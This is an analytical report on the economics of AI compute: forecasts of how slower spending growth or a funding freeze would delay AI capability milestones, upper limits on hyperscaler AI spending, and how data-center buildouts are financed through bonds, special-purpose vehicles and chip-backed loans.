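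Even a developer with plenty of researchers, human or artificial, could run short of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for experiments, for running AI research assistants and for training the final model. A frozen budget would limit all three. Better ideas are therefore unlikely to replace all of the missing compute over the first few years, though they could quite plausibly replace some of it.

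### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues take the view that methods need compute and work out what follows. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(Q × C)

yearly change in Q ∝ Q^(1−p) × X^q

C is training compute, X is compute for experiments, and Q is the quality of the methods, expressed as a multiplier on training compute. F converts the product of C and Q into a time horizon. The exponent p measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and q measures how much experiments help. The model leaves out researchers' labour, so it assumes that software alone cannot cause acceleration.

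When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, Q eventually grows q/p times as fast. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the research budget, the equations combine into:

growth in time horizon = s × (1 + q/p) × growth in research compute

Here s is the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more training compute. The growth rates are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the horizon's doubling time. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at 0.454 and, based on other work, take q/p to be about 0.95. Together, these values imply that the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as research compute.

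The result depends on s staying constant. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is consistent with a constant s. To test this further, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same methods. A single value of s explained 91 percent of the variation, and 95 percent after an adjustment for the amount of training text. But the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models, and the test covered only two families.

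The projection of future compute uses OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, as reported in the press in 2025, and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving as before. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This projection was then compared with a continuation of the historical trend.

| Time horizon | Success rate | Version of the model | Delay |
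|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | Constant s | 2 years |
| One week | 50% | s falls as compute grows | 7 years |
| One month | 50% | Constant s | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | Constant s | 7 years |

The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher success rates because models reach them later, after more years of slow growth. Adding human researchers makes little difference. When compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

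Measurements from 2026 suggest that the forecast's starting point is out of date. The forecast assumes that time horizons double every seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. Going from 16 hours to a one-month horizon, about 167 working hours, takes 3.4 more doublings. Even at seven months per doubling, models would reach it in early 2028, before most of the projected slowdown. The four-year delay for that milestone would then nearly disappear, but longer horizons and higher success rates would still be delayed.

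Spending has not slowed yet either. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold. Because compute is also getting cheaper, OpenAI's rate means about 4.5 times as much compute each year. By the equation above, the time horizon should then double roughly every six months, about half as fast as METR measured. Two explanations fit the measurements. Compute may matter more than Whitfill and colleagues estimated, in which case a shortage of money would slow progress more. Or reasoning methods may have given a boost that had little to do with spending, in which case a shortage would slow progress less.

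### A two-year freeze in spending

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how far a funding shock would slow capabilities. Such a shock became easier to imagine when credit tightened in autumn 2026. Suppose a developer rents its chips and has tripled its compute spending every year. At the start of 2027 it stops increasing its orders, and two years later it goes back to tripling them every year.

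A developer that stops increasing its spending still receives the compute it has already ordered. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of one to two years for a data center that costs about $3 billion, and two to three years for the largest sites. With a lead time of 18 months, the developer's compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year until the middle of 2028. For the next two years, it grows only as fast as compute per dollar improves, by 49 percent a year. Training and releasing a model takes about six more months, so users don't notice the slowdown before 2029.

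The table sets compute and time horizon to 1 at the start of 2027. It uses the slower, seven-month doubling time as the normal pace.

| Start of | Compute, no freeze | Compute, freeze | Time horizon, no freeze | Time horizon, freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2029 | 20 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 2030 | 89 | 17 | 35 | 15 |
| 2031 | 399 | 44 | 116 | 20 |

On a logarithmic scale, growth of 49 percent a year is 27 percent of the normal rate (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 4.47). The two slow years therefore bring about six months of normal progress, and every later milestone arrives about 18 months late. The freeze has no visible effect on new models in 2028. Progress is slowest in 2029 and 2030, when the developer is already increasing its orders again.

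The lag could be longer. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because the companies would learn to use what they had more efficiently.

The size of the delay depends far more on one input than on the others:

| Change to the example | Delay |
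|---|---|
| No change | 18 months |
| Compute per dollar improves by 36% or 66% a year | 19 or 16 months |
| Spending had grown 2.2-fold or 4-fold a year | 16 or 19 months |
| Spending halves at the start, then stays flat | 23 months |
| Better methods add 0.1 units a year whatever happens to compute | 14 months |
| The same, with 0.3 units a year | 8 months |
| The same, with 0.5 units a year | Under 2 months |

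The last three rows use Ho and colleagues' range for progress at fixed compute. Nobody has measured how that rate changes when a leading developer's experiments stop growing. The lead time affects the slowdown's timing but hardly affects its size.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that the pace of progress depends on the amount of research compute rather than its growth, and that quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. By the middle of 2030, the developer in the example has a ninth of the compute it would otherwise have had. Under these assumptions, it would advance a third as fast as a developer with equally capable models and the full amount of compute.

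Developers could partly offset a slowdown in spending. Epoch AI estimates that by moving chips from other uses, they could keep training compute growing 5-fold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slows. Serving models more efficiently would free some of those chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Training for longer will help less than it used to. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, a limit developers were likely to reach around 2027.

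### If the AI bubble bursts

In a freeze, developers keep spending as much as they did before. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply cut investment in scaling if it fails to bring in revenue. People who expect such cuts disagree about how they would affect capabilities.

The optimistic argument is that the strongest companies would survive and pick up chips, half-built sites and researchers at low prices. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, a survivor could own and run two gigawatts for training and two for customers for $34 billion a year. Alphabet could pay that from its older businesses. Anthropic took in nearly as much in the first nine months of 2026, although it also has staff and other costs.

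Nesov makes the pessimistic case, describing a scenario he does not expect, in which AI falls short of a transformative commercial success by about 2029 and reasoning training also disappoints. He calculates that the compute of the largest training systems grows about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, mostly because companies spend more on each one. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. Removing the chip makers' profit margins would bring that date forward by less than three years. After a commenter objected that chip production would keep expanding, the two settled on about 2045.

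His estimate could understate the slowdown. Another commenter pointed out that chip makers use sales revenue to pay for the research that improves chips. If AI companies stopped increasing their chip purchases each year, compute per dollar might improve more slowly too.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different lengths of time. Suppose a survivor takes over enough capacity to quadruple its compute, which equals about 11 months of normal growth in the example above. If rents also halve, its budget buys twice as much, which adds another five or six months. Together these gains nearly cancel the 18-month delay from a two-year freeze. But they come only once, while each further year of flat spending adds about nine months of delay. After ten years of flat spending in total, the survivor would be about six years behind the old trend.

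The gains from taking over rivals' chips also go to one company, so the industry as a whole would slow even if its leader did not. The surviving company would take on its rivals' customers along with their chips, leaving less of the new capacity for research.

The telecom bust after 2000 offers a limited comparison. Companies had borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre ahead of demand, and many failed, including Global Crossing in 2002. Nesov, without giving a source, puts the largest projects of that boom, by Global Crossing and Level 3, at $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. The four largest hyperscalers planned to spend an average of more than $180 billion each in 2026. Investment in networks and computing therefore did recover from the bust, but the recovery took many years and different companies led it.

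Buyers of bankrupt telecom networks got fibre that would last for decades and could carry more data each time they replaced the equipment at its ends. A failed AI company's chips would age much faster. If servers lose 28 percent of their value a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, only 37 percent remains after three years. The buildings and power connections last longer, like the fibre, so a surviving company could fill them with new chips. But servers make up more than half of a site's up-front cost, so the company would still have to find most of the money again.

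## Setting an upper limit on AI spending

AI spending can grow faster than the economy for years, but not forever, and the upper limit depends on who would pay. An analyst can estimate that limit from the cash the paying companies generate, the amount they could borrow, the share of national output that past building booms took, or the revenue that would repay the spending. These estimates range from a few hundred billion dollars a year to more than a trillion, and companies have already exceeded some of them.

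### Current spending and plans

The four largest hyperscalers raised their capex plans for 2026 during the year. Fitzgerald lists them, using his own estimate for Microsoft in January:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
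| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

By the end of September, the four companies had spent over $515 billion of this. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) gives a projected total for 2026 of over $800 billion with Oracle included, compared with about $97 billion in 2020.

Totals for 2027 differ mainly because analysts count different companies. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, so Fitzgerald thinks the four will together spend about $1 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for the hyperscalers. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce forecasts more than $1.5 trillion, up from $957 billion in 2026, for nine companies, four of them Chinese.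 Neither Fitzgerald's four nor TrendForce's nine include the rocket company SpaceX, which also builds AI data centers. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus sites in Tennessee.

### The payers' operating cash flow

A company can spend the cash from its operations without borrowing or selling shares, so operating cash flow is the most cautious upper limit on its AI spending. Companies report this figure every quarter.

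Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest reported quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover its spending. Together, the five companies' operations generated $198.6 billion, or about $794 billion a year at that pace, though the annual figure is rough because Amazon earns more at the end of the year.

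The five companies have exceeded this ceiling and plan to go further above it. Bank of America expects a cash shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027. If that means capex minus operating cash flow, the hyperscalers would still pay for about 86 percent of their spending themselves. Operating cash flow also grows, so a ceiling calculated from 2026 accounts will be too low for 2028. Oracle forecasts that its capex will peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and then fall, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). After that, it expects to fund its growth without outside money.

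Shareholders can hold spending below what a company's accounts would allow. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent after its third-quarter results, erasing $500 billion of market value, although investors were also worried about slow growth in its search business. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, calls this the worst trading day in the company's history. In a Bank of America survey that November, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies in general to invest more. Customers seemed less worried. None of the 180 technology executives at large US companies surveyed by PYMNTS Intelligence between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

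### What the payers could borrow

The five hyperscalers generate nearly $800 billion a year in operating cash flow, so they can carry a lot of debt. If, for illustration, lenders let them take on new debt equal to one year of operating cash flow, spread over three years, the loans would add about $265 billion a year and raise the spending limit to roughly $1.06 trillion a year. At 5 percent interest, the whole debt would cost $40 billion a year, a twentieth of their operating cash flow. After three years the borrowed money would be gone, and spending would have to fall unless cash flow had grown.

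Recent borrowing has been about this large. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24. Alphabet has also planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta has planned to sell $95 billion with support from chip makers.

But lenders can change their minds within a few months, which makes borrowing capacity the least stable of the four ceilings. Parekh (2026) reports in a newsletter post, *AI*, that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. One of CoreWeave's bonds fell so far in price that it yielded more than 15 percent. By its chief executive's account, Nebius had raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion its planned data centers need. The ceiling is therefore much lower for neoclouds such as these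 than for Microsoft. Adding up the debt that the strongest companies could carry overstates what the industry can borrow, unless those companies are willing to borrow on behalf of the weaker ones.

### A share of national output

Past building booms show what share of their output countries have been willing to put into a single new technology. Using that share as a ceiling on AI spending avoids guessing at the future finances of particular companies, some of which may not survive. The ceiling also allows for economic growth, because it rises with output.

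Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States would invest $10.3 trillion in AI data centers from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. He prices a gigawatt at about $41 billion and expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, which comes to $7.5 trillion. Most of the rest would pay for early work on another 118 gigawatts. In an October revision, he lowered the total to about $9 trillion, or 3.2 percent of GDP, according to The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet*. His March 2026 draft had estimated $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent.

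The historical shares also changed between versions:

| Boom in the United States | Years in the March draft | Share of GDP in the March draft | Share in later accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% | 2.24% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% | Just over 1% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| AI data centers | 2025–2032 | 2.8% | 3.63%, then 3.2% |

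The later railway figure covers 1870–1890, according to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*. The highway figure comes from CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, and the electrification and telecoms figures come from Parekh, who calls them peaks. The March draft gives averages over each boom, which are lower than spending in the peak years. Railways are the largest earlier boom in both versions, but the order of the others changes, so only the railway comparison is reliable enough to use as an upper limit.

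AI equipment also wears out much sooner than a railway line. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, and a third is property and power supply. If the same split holds for the whole 3.63 percent, the longer-lived part takes about 1.2 percent of GDP, close to the shares for highways and telecoms. But a country that wants to keep its AI capacity has to keep replacing its chips after the boom.

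Van Nieuwerburgh's September figures, with the 5 percent yearly growth he assumed in March, imply a US GDP of about $31 trillion in 2026, $34 trillion in 2028 and $38 trillion in 2030. Spending at the railway share would be about $700 billion in 2026 and $850 billion in 2030. The five hyperscalers' total for 2026 is already higher, at over $800 billion. If only three-quarters of it goes to AI, that is about $600 billion, or 1.9 percent of GDP, and some of that pays for sites abroad. AI spending is therefore near the railway share but has probably not passed it.

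No economic law prevents a country from spending a larger share of GDP on AI than was spent on railways. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) notes that the United States spent around 4.5 percent of GDP on nuclear weapons for several years after the Second World War. The government paid for those weapons with taxes and did not need a return. Private investors paid for most of the railways and telecom networks, and both booms ended in a bust, so those shares of GDP show how much investors spent before many of them lost money.

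### The revenue that would repay the outlay

Investors who expect a return will eventually stop paying if revenue does not arrive. A ceiling based on revenue is the only one of the four that accounts for whether the spending is worthwhile, but it also requires the most guesswork.

In his October revision, Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the US AI sector would need about $3.55 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to earn 10 percent on the $9 trillion. That is about 39 cents of yearly revenue for each dollar invested, and turning the ratio round gives a ceiling:

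justified investment ≈ expected yearly revenue ÷ 0.39

CNA reports an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of around $100 billion a year. That would justify about $250 billion of total investment, less than a third of what the five hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 alone. Hyperscalers also sell their own AI services, but most of the current spending still makes sense only if revenue grows enormously. The two developers' revenue would have to grow by roughly 80 percent a year until 2032 to reach the $3.7 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh calculated in September.

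Kshirsagar (2026), in *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?*, asks where such revenue could come from. AI companies can take a share of the extra output that AI makes possible, or they can take money that employers now pay to workers. He uses three scenarios from the Anthropic Institute for AI's addition to US GDP in 2030:

| Scenario | Addition to GDP | Yearly gain | $3.55 trillion as a share of the gain |
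|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | $540 billion | 657% |
| Substantial | 8.3% | $2.8 trillion | 127% |
| Extreme | 32.4% | $10.9 trillion | 33% |

In the substantial scenario, AI companies would fall $750 billion short of the revenue target even if they kept the entire gain. Making up the difference from wages would take nearly 5 percent of the roughly $16 trillion that the United States spends on labour each year. If the companies kept half of the gain, which is more realistic in a competitive market, they would need over 13 percent. The comparison is approximate because the revenue target is for 2032 and the gains are for 2030. American companies also sell AI abroad, which would make the target easier to reach.

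The consultancy Bain & Company's estimate is different, at more than $4.2 trillion in new revenue over the next five years. It argues that gains in existing markets would not be enough and that new markets, such as AI-guided robots, would have to appear. The Indian Express also reports that the bank JP Morgan warned in August that broad productivity gains in the United States "remain elusive".

A ceiling based on revenue can take years to limit spending, because investors commit money based on expected revenue and find out later whether they were right. It is therefore a poor guide to spending in 2027, but more useful for judging whether spending can stay at that level into the 2030s.

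### How earlier ceilings turned out

In 2018, Carey estimated when AI experiments would become unaffordable. The compute used in the largest experiments had been doubling every 3.5 months, and their cost was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years even as chips got cheaper. He estimated that the largest, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, had cost about $10 million. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the whole research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. He assumed that the US government could spend 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion, based on a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Companies would then reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Much cheaper hardware could extend this to ten years.

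Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it did not end for lack of money. GPT-4 finished training in 2022, around when companies were due to reach the $20 billion limit, but its hardware had cost only $800 million. The compute used in training has since grown about fivefold a year, roughly half the rate that Carey extrapolated. He had described his dates as upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner.

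Carey's $20 billion limit is now far below what a company can afford. Amazon's capex plan for 2026 is 11 times as large, because its older businesses have grown since 2018 and customers now pay for AI. Carey treated willingness to pay as fixed, which is the most common error in setting a spending limit. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar assumption when it described $2 billion for training one very large model as well within a nation-state's budget. Two years later, OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute.

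CSET's main calculation extended a doubling time of 3.4 months until one model would cost as much as the entire US economy produces in a year. That point would come in June 2026 if the price of compute stayed the same, in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The largest training runs actually cost around $1 billion, less than 1/20,000 of US annual output. CSET expected a gap like this, since it extended the trend to show that it would soon break, and the largest models of 2020 and 2021 had already fallen below it. CSET also expected progress to come far more from efficiency than from much larger amounts of compute. This has held up less well, because developers became more efficient but also kept increasing their spending.

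The calculation is useful because changing the price of compute by a large factor moved the date by less than a year. When spending grows quickly, a tenfold error in the ceiling changes the date spending reaches it by only a year or two, so the growth rate needs a more careful estimate than the ceiling does.

Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, looked at returns as well as costs. His ceiling for AI investment, written as a formula, is:

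ceiling = GDP × productivity gain × share of the gain that AI companies keep

He assumed that AI raises productivity by 3 percent in the nine-tenths of the economy outside the digital sector, which adds 2.7 percent to GDP, and that AI companies keep half of that gain. For the advanced economies, with a GDP of $75 trillion, these assumptions give a ceiling of about $1 trillion, which he called a "credible choke-point".

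TrendForce's nine companies will nearly reach that sum in 2026 and pass it in 2027, though not all of their capex is for AI. Spending has approached the choke point without a 3 percent productivity gain because investors are paying for gains they expect later. Martens may still prove right about their returns. His formula counts only one year of the gain, which would justify about $5 trillion if it lasted five years. But the formula also credits AI with the full 3 percent, and counting only the increase over the existing growth of about 1.5 percent a year would halve the ceiling.

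Martens also extrapolated costs to $2.5 trillion of AI investment in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035, spread over five companies. He gives the 2030 figure as 7 percent of world GDP, but by his own numbers it is 7 percent of world investment and under 2 percent of GDP. The 2035 figure is more than everything the world would produce that year, and he rightly presents it as proof that the trend cannot continue. Using the trend to predict spending would be the opposite error to Carey's, because it would treat past growth as evidence that someone will pay for more.

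### A $150 billion system in 2028 and a $900 billion one in 2030

Continuing the sixfold price rise of 2024–2026 gives these two sums for the largest training system. They look different against each ceiling:

| Ceiling | $150 billion in 2028 | $900 billion in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers' operating cash flow, $794 billion a year | 19% of one year | 113% of one year |
| Their new debt in 2027, as forecast by Goldman Sachs, $400 billion | 38% | 225% |
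| US GDP in that year (railways averaged 2.24%) | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Yearly revenue needed to repay the system | $59 billion | $355 billion |

A rich company could pay for the 2028 system. The five hyperscalers generate an average of $159 billion each in operating cash flow a year, so one of them could build it over two years with about half of that cash. Some companies already plan to spend on this scale. Microsoft's Fairwater site should cost over $100 billion by late 2027, and SpaceX intends to spend more than that in a single year, though neither would necessarily use all of the money for one training system. The revenue ceiling is the tightest limit, because one system would need sales equal to more than half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

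No single company could pay for the 2030 system on similar terms. Even if hyperscalers' operating cash flow grew by 20 percent a year, the average hyperscaler would generate about $600 billion in 2029 and 2030 combined, two-thirds of the price. It would have to borrow the rest, and would have nothing left for serving customers or replacing old chips. The system would also take a larger share of one year's GDP than railways took in an average year. Rivals would want their own systems, and three would cost $2.7 trillion, or 7 percent of GDP. Spreading the cost over two years would halve these shares, but three systems would still take a much larger share than railways did.

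Someone could still build the $900 billion system. Several companies might share it, or a government might pay for it on national security grounds. AI revenue might also grow so fast that cash flows in 2030 are far larger than in 2026. Forecasters who include the system should state which of these they assume.

A ceiling on spending would slow the growth of compute without stopping it. Suppose that companies can only double the price of the largest system between 2028 and 2030, to $300 billion. If each dollar buys 2.2 times as much compute, the 2030 system would have 4.4 times the compute of the 2028 one, instead of 14 times. Compute would then grow at 56 percent of the earlier pace (ln 4.4 ÷ ln 14).

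## Tracing where the money comes from and on what terms

How close AI spending comes to these ceilings depends on who funds it. A company can spend its own cash immediately but may soon run out. Borrowing lets it spend more, but lenders expect repayment whether or not AI earns anything, and they can refuse to lend again. Large projects often combine several of the sources in this table.

| Source | Who puts up the money | Who owns the asset | Who bears the loss if AI earns too little |
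|---|---|---|---|
| Retained cash | The company | The company | Its shareholders |
| Share sale | New shareholders | The company | Old and new shareholders |
| Corporate bond | Insurers, pension funds and other investors | The company | Shareholders, then bondholders |
| Special-purpose vehicle | Investment funds and insurers | The vehicle | The tenant, as far as its lease and guarantee reach, then the vehicle's owners and lenders |
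| Loan secured on chips | Investment funds and banks | The borrower, unless it defaults | The borrower's shareholders, then any guarantor and the lenders |
| Long lease | The landlord and its lenders | The landlord owns the building, and often the tenant owns the chips | The tenant while it can pay, then the landlord |
| Circular financing | A supplier of chips or compute | The customer, or a company it rents from | The supplier, which can lose its investment and its sales together |

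### Retained cash and share sales

A company can spend its own cash without outside approval, so this money moves fastest. It funded most of the early AI boom, according to a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) annual report summarised by Quartz (2026). *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026) compared the hyperscalers' expected capex for 2026 with their operating cash flow. Oracle was expected to spend about twice its operating cash flow, and Amazon somewhat more than its own. Alphabet and Meta had a small surplus, though the cash flow of both has since fallen short of their capex, and only Microsoft had a large surplus.

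A company that needs more money can sell new shares. The buyers have no right to repayment, so the company can spend their money on experiments that may earn nothing for years, and it cannot go bankrupt by failing to repay them. Share sales suit AI developers, which own few assets a lender could seize. Anthropic's stock market debut is one example of such a sale. In return, the existing owners give up part of the company and often some of their votes.

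AI companies already receive 87 percent of venture capital, or investment in young private companies, according to BIS figures in Fortune (2026). They cannot raise much more by drawing it away from other start-ups, so larger sums have to come from stock markets, other big investors or lenders.

Lenders have become much more important within a year. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that shareholders' money was paying for most of the AI boom, so a fall in share prices would not necessarily spread through the financial system. Realtid's *IMF* compares this with the fund's October 2026 report, which found that hyperscalers now issue 10 percent of the world's investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from under 1 percent in 2024.

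### Corporate bonds

A bond is a loan that a company divides up and sells to many investors. The company must pay interest and return the money on a fixed date, regardless of how its data centers perform. Bondholders have a claim on the whole company, so someone who lends to Alphabet for AI is relying mostly on its search advertising revenue for repayment.

Bonds let hyperscalers raise very large sums quickly and fairly cheaply. On 30 October 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds after receiving orders for $125 billion. The 30-year bonds yielded 0.98 percentage points more than US government bonds. Eufinger and Sakasai report that the five hyperscalers' bond sales rose from $20 billion in 2024 to $109 billion in 2025, with about $90 billion of that in the last four months of the year. Most of the bonds run for five years or longer, and investors cannot ask for their money back early. If the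 companies could no longer sell bonds, they could still finish the projects they had already financed and would cut later ones first.

Higher interest rates hardly slow the strongest borrowers. By October 2026 even Meta had to offer more than 7 percent interest, and riskier data center companies more than 9 percent, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). Part of the rise came from the ten-year US government bond rate, which had passed 5.3 percent. One extra percentage point on a $30 billion bond costs Meta $300 million a year, about 0.2 percent of its planned capital spending for 2026.

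A lack of buyers would slow them more. Investment funds limit how much debt they hold from any one borrower or industry (Inc. Russia, 2026), so even a sound company can run out of lenders. Goldman Sachs considers these limits the tightest constraint on further AI borrowing, according to ANI's *AI-related debt exposure touches USD 687 billion as financing commitments mount*. Hyperscalers have responded by seeking lenders abroad. Alphabet raised nearly $60 billion in dollars, euros, yen and other currencies in about four months, and only about 55 percent of its bond debt is now in dollars, according to Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo*.

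Oracle has less room to borrow than Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that in October 2026, insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years cost a record 3.25 percent of the insured sum per year. The cost of insuring the other three companies' debt also hit records, but at much lower levels.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

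A hyperscaler can also have someone else borrow. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital agreed on financing for Hyperion, a planned five-gigawatt data center in Louisiana. Eufinger and Sakasai count $27 billion of private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and similar lenders instead of banks or the public bond market. The law firm White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* puts the whole deal at $30 billion, and the owners probably supplied the difference. This covers only part of the campus, which would cost about $190 billion with chips at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt.

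White & Case and the BIS describe how such deals usually work:

1. The hyperscaler and a private credit firm set up a joint company, in which the hyperscaler takes the smaller stake.
2. The joint company owns a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company whose only job is to own the site and its equipment.
3. Private credit funds, insurers and other investors supply the debt.
4. The hyperscaler usually pays if construction runs late or over budget.
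5. The hyperscaler rents the finished site, and its rent pays the interest and repays the debt. It commonly pays for property tax, insurance and maintenance as well.

Companies prefer short leases because chips age quickly, but the debt on a site may take much longer to repay, so lenders could lose money if the tenant leaves early. Meta dealt with this by giving a residual-value guarantee, a promise to pay the difference if the site is worth less than an agreed amount. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), citing Fortune, puts the guarantee at $28 billion.

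If, for example, Meta left when the agreed value was $25 billion and the site would sell for $15 billion, it would owe $10 billion. The guarantee is slightly larger than the $27 billion of private credit, so unless its conditions are narrow, the lenders depend on Meta's ability to pay, much as its bondholders do.

Meta's own accounts look very different from those of a company that has borrowed $27 billion. Under American accounting rules, the parts of such a deal appear as follows:

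| Part of the deal | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The $27 billion of debt | In the vehicle's accounts, not Meta's |
| Meta's minority stake | Among Meta's investments |
| The lease before it begins | In the notes to Meta's accounts |
| The lease once it begins | On Meta's balance sheet, for the years it has committed to |
| Rent | As a running cost, year by year, instead of as capex at the start |
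| The guarantee | As no liability while Meta considers a payment unlikely |

The length of a lease greatly affects the liability the tenant reports. With a hypothetical rent of $3 billion a year and a 6 percent interest rate, a four-year lease adds about $10 billion to the tenant's liabilities, and a 20-year lease adds about $34 billion. A company that signs for four years and intends to renew reports the smaller figure, although it may end up paying just as much rent.

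The deal sped up building because Meta kept its cash and could still sell $30 billion of its own bonds in the same month. But according to White & Case, private credit typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank's construction loan. On $27 billion, that is $405–540 million a year. The rent also uses cash in later years that Meta could otherwise spend on new sites.

### Loans secured on chips

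A neocloud offers its chips as collateral because it has no advertising business to borrow against. If it stops paying, the lender can take the chips and rent them out or sell them. The lender is safe only while the chips are worth more than the remaining debt.

Yarrow, an invented neocloud, buys 10,000 chips with their servers for $500 million. Its shareholders put in $100 million, and it borrows the other $400 million at 10 percent interest. It will repay the loan over five years, in yearly amounts of $100 million, $90 million, $80 million, $70 million and $60 million, plus interest. Customers rent the chips for 72 million chip-hours a year, about 82 percent of the hours available, and running the chips costs $40 million a year. Yarrow expects to charge $3.00 per chip-hour in the first year and 15 percent less in each following year, and to scrap the chips after six years.

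A buyer would pay for the cash that the chips can still earn, counting later cash for less:

value now = (this year's rent − running costs + value in a year) ÷ 1.10

By this formula the chips are worth $506 million on the first day, slightly more than they cost. In the first year they earn $176 million after running costs. Yarrow pays the lender $140 million and keeps $36 million in reserve.

In the second year, a new generation of chips arrives and rents fall further than Yarrow planned. The table shows the debt and the value of the chips, in millions of dollars, for three possible rental prices in that year. In each case, the rental price then falls by 15 percent a year.

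| Start of | Debt still owed | Value at $2.55, as planned | Value at $2.00 | Value at $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 300 | 380 | 266 | 161 |
| Year 3 | 210 | 275 | 188 | 109 |
| Year 4 | 130 | 186 | 125 | 69 |
| Year 5 | 60 | 112 | 73 | 37 |

At $2.00 an hour, the rent is 22 percent below plan, but the chips' value falls further, to 30 percent below plan, because they cost as much to run as before. Yarrow then owes more than the chips are worth. Its reserve covers the gap for two years, but Yarrow runs out of money in the fourth year. At $1.50 an hour, it earns $68 million in the second year but owes the lender $120 million, so it defaults almost immediately.

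Yarrow's shareholders then lose their $100 million. If the lender can sell the chips for $161 million, it is still short $139 million of the $300 million it is owed. A guarantee for 25 percent of the purchase price would cover $125 million of that shortfall. The lender might get less than $161 million for the chips, because every other lender in its position could be selling at the same time.

A five-year contract at a fixed price would protect Yarrow from falling rents for as long as the customer could pay. But rents are most likely to collapse when AI companies are short of money, which is also when customers are most likely to break their contracts.

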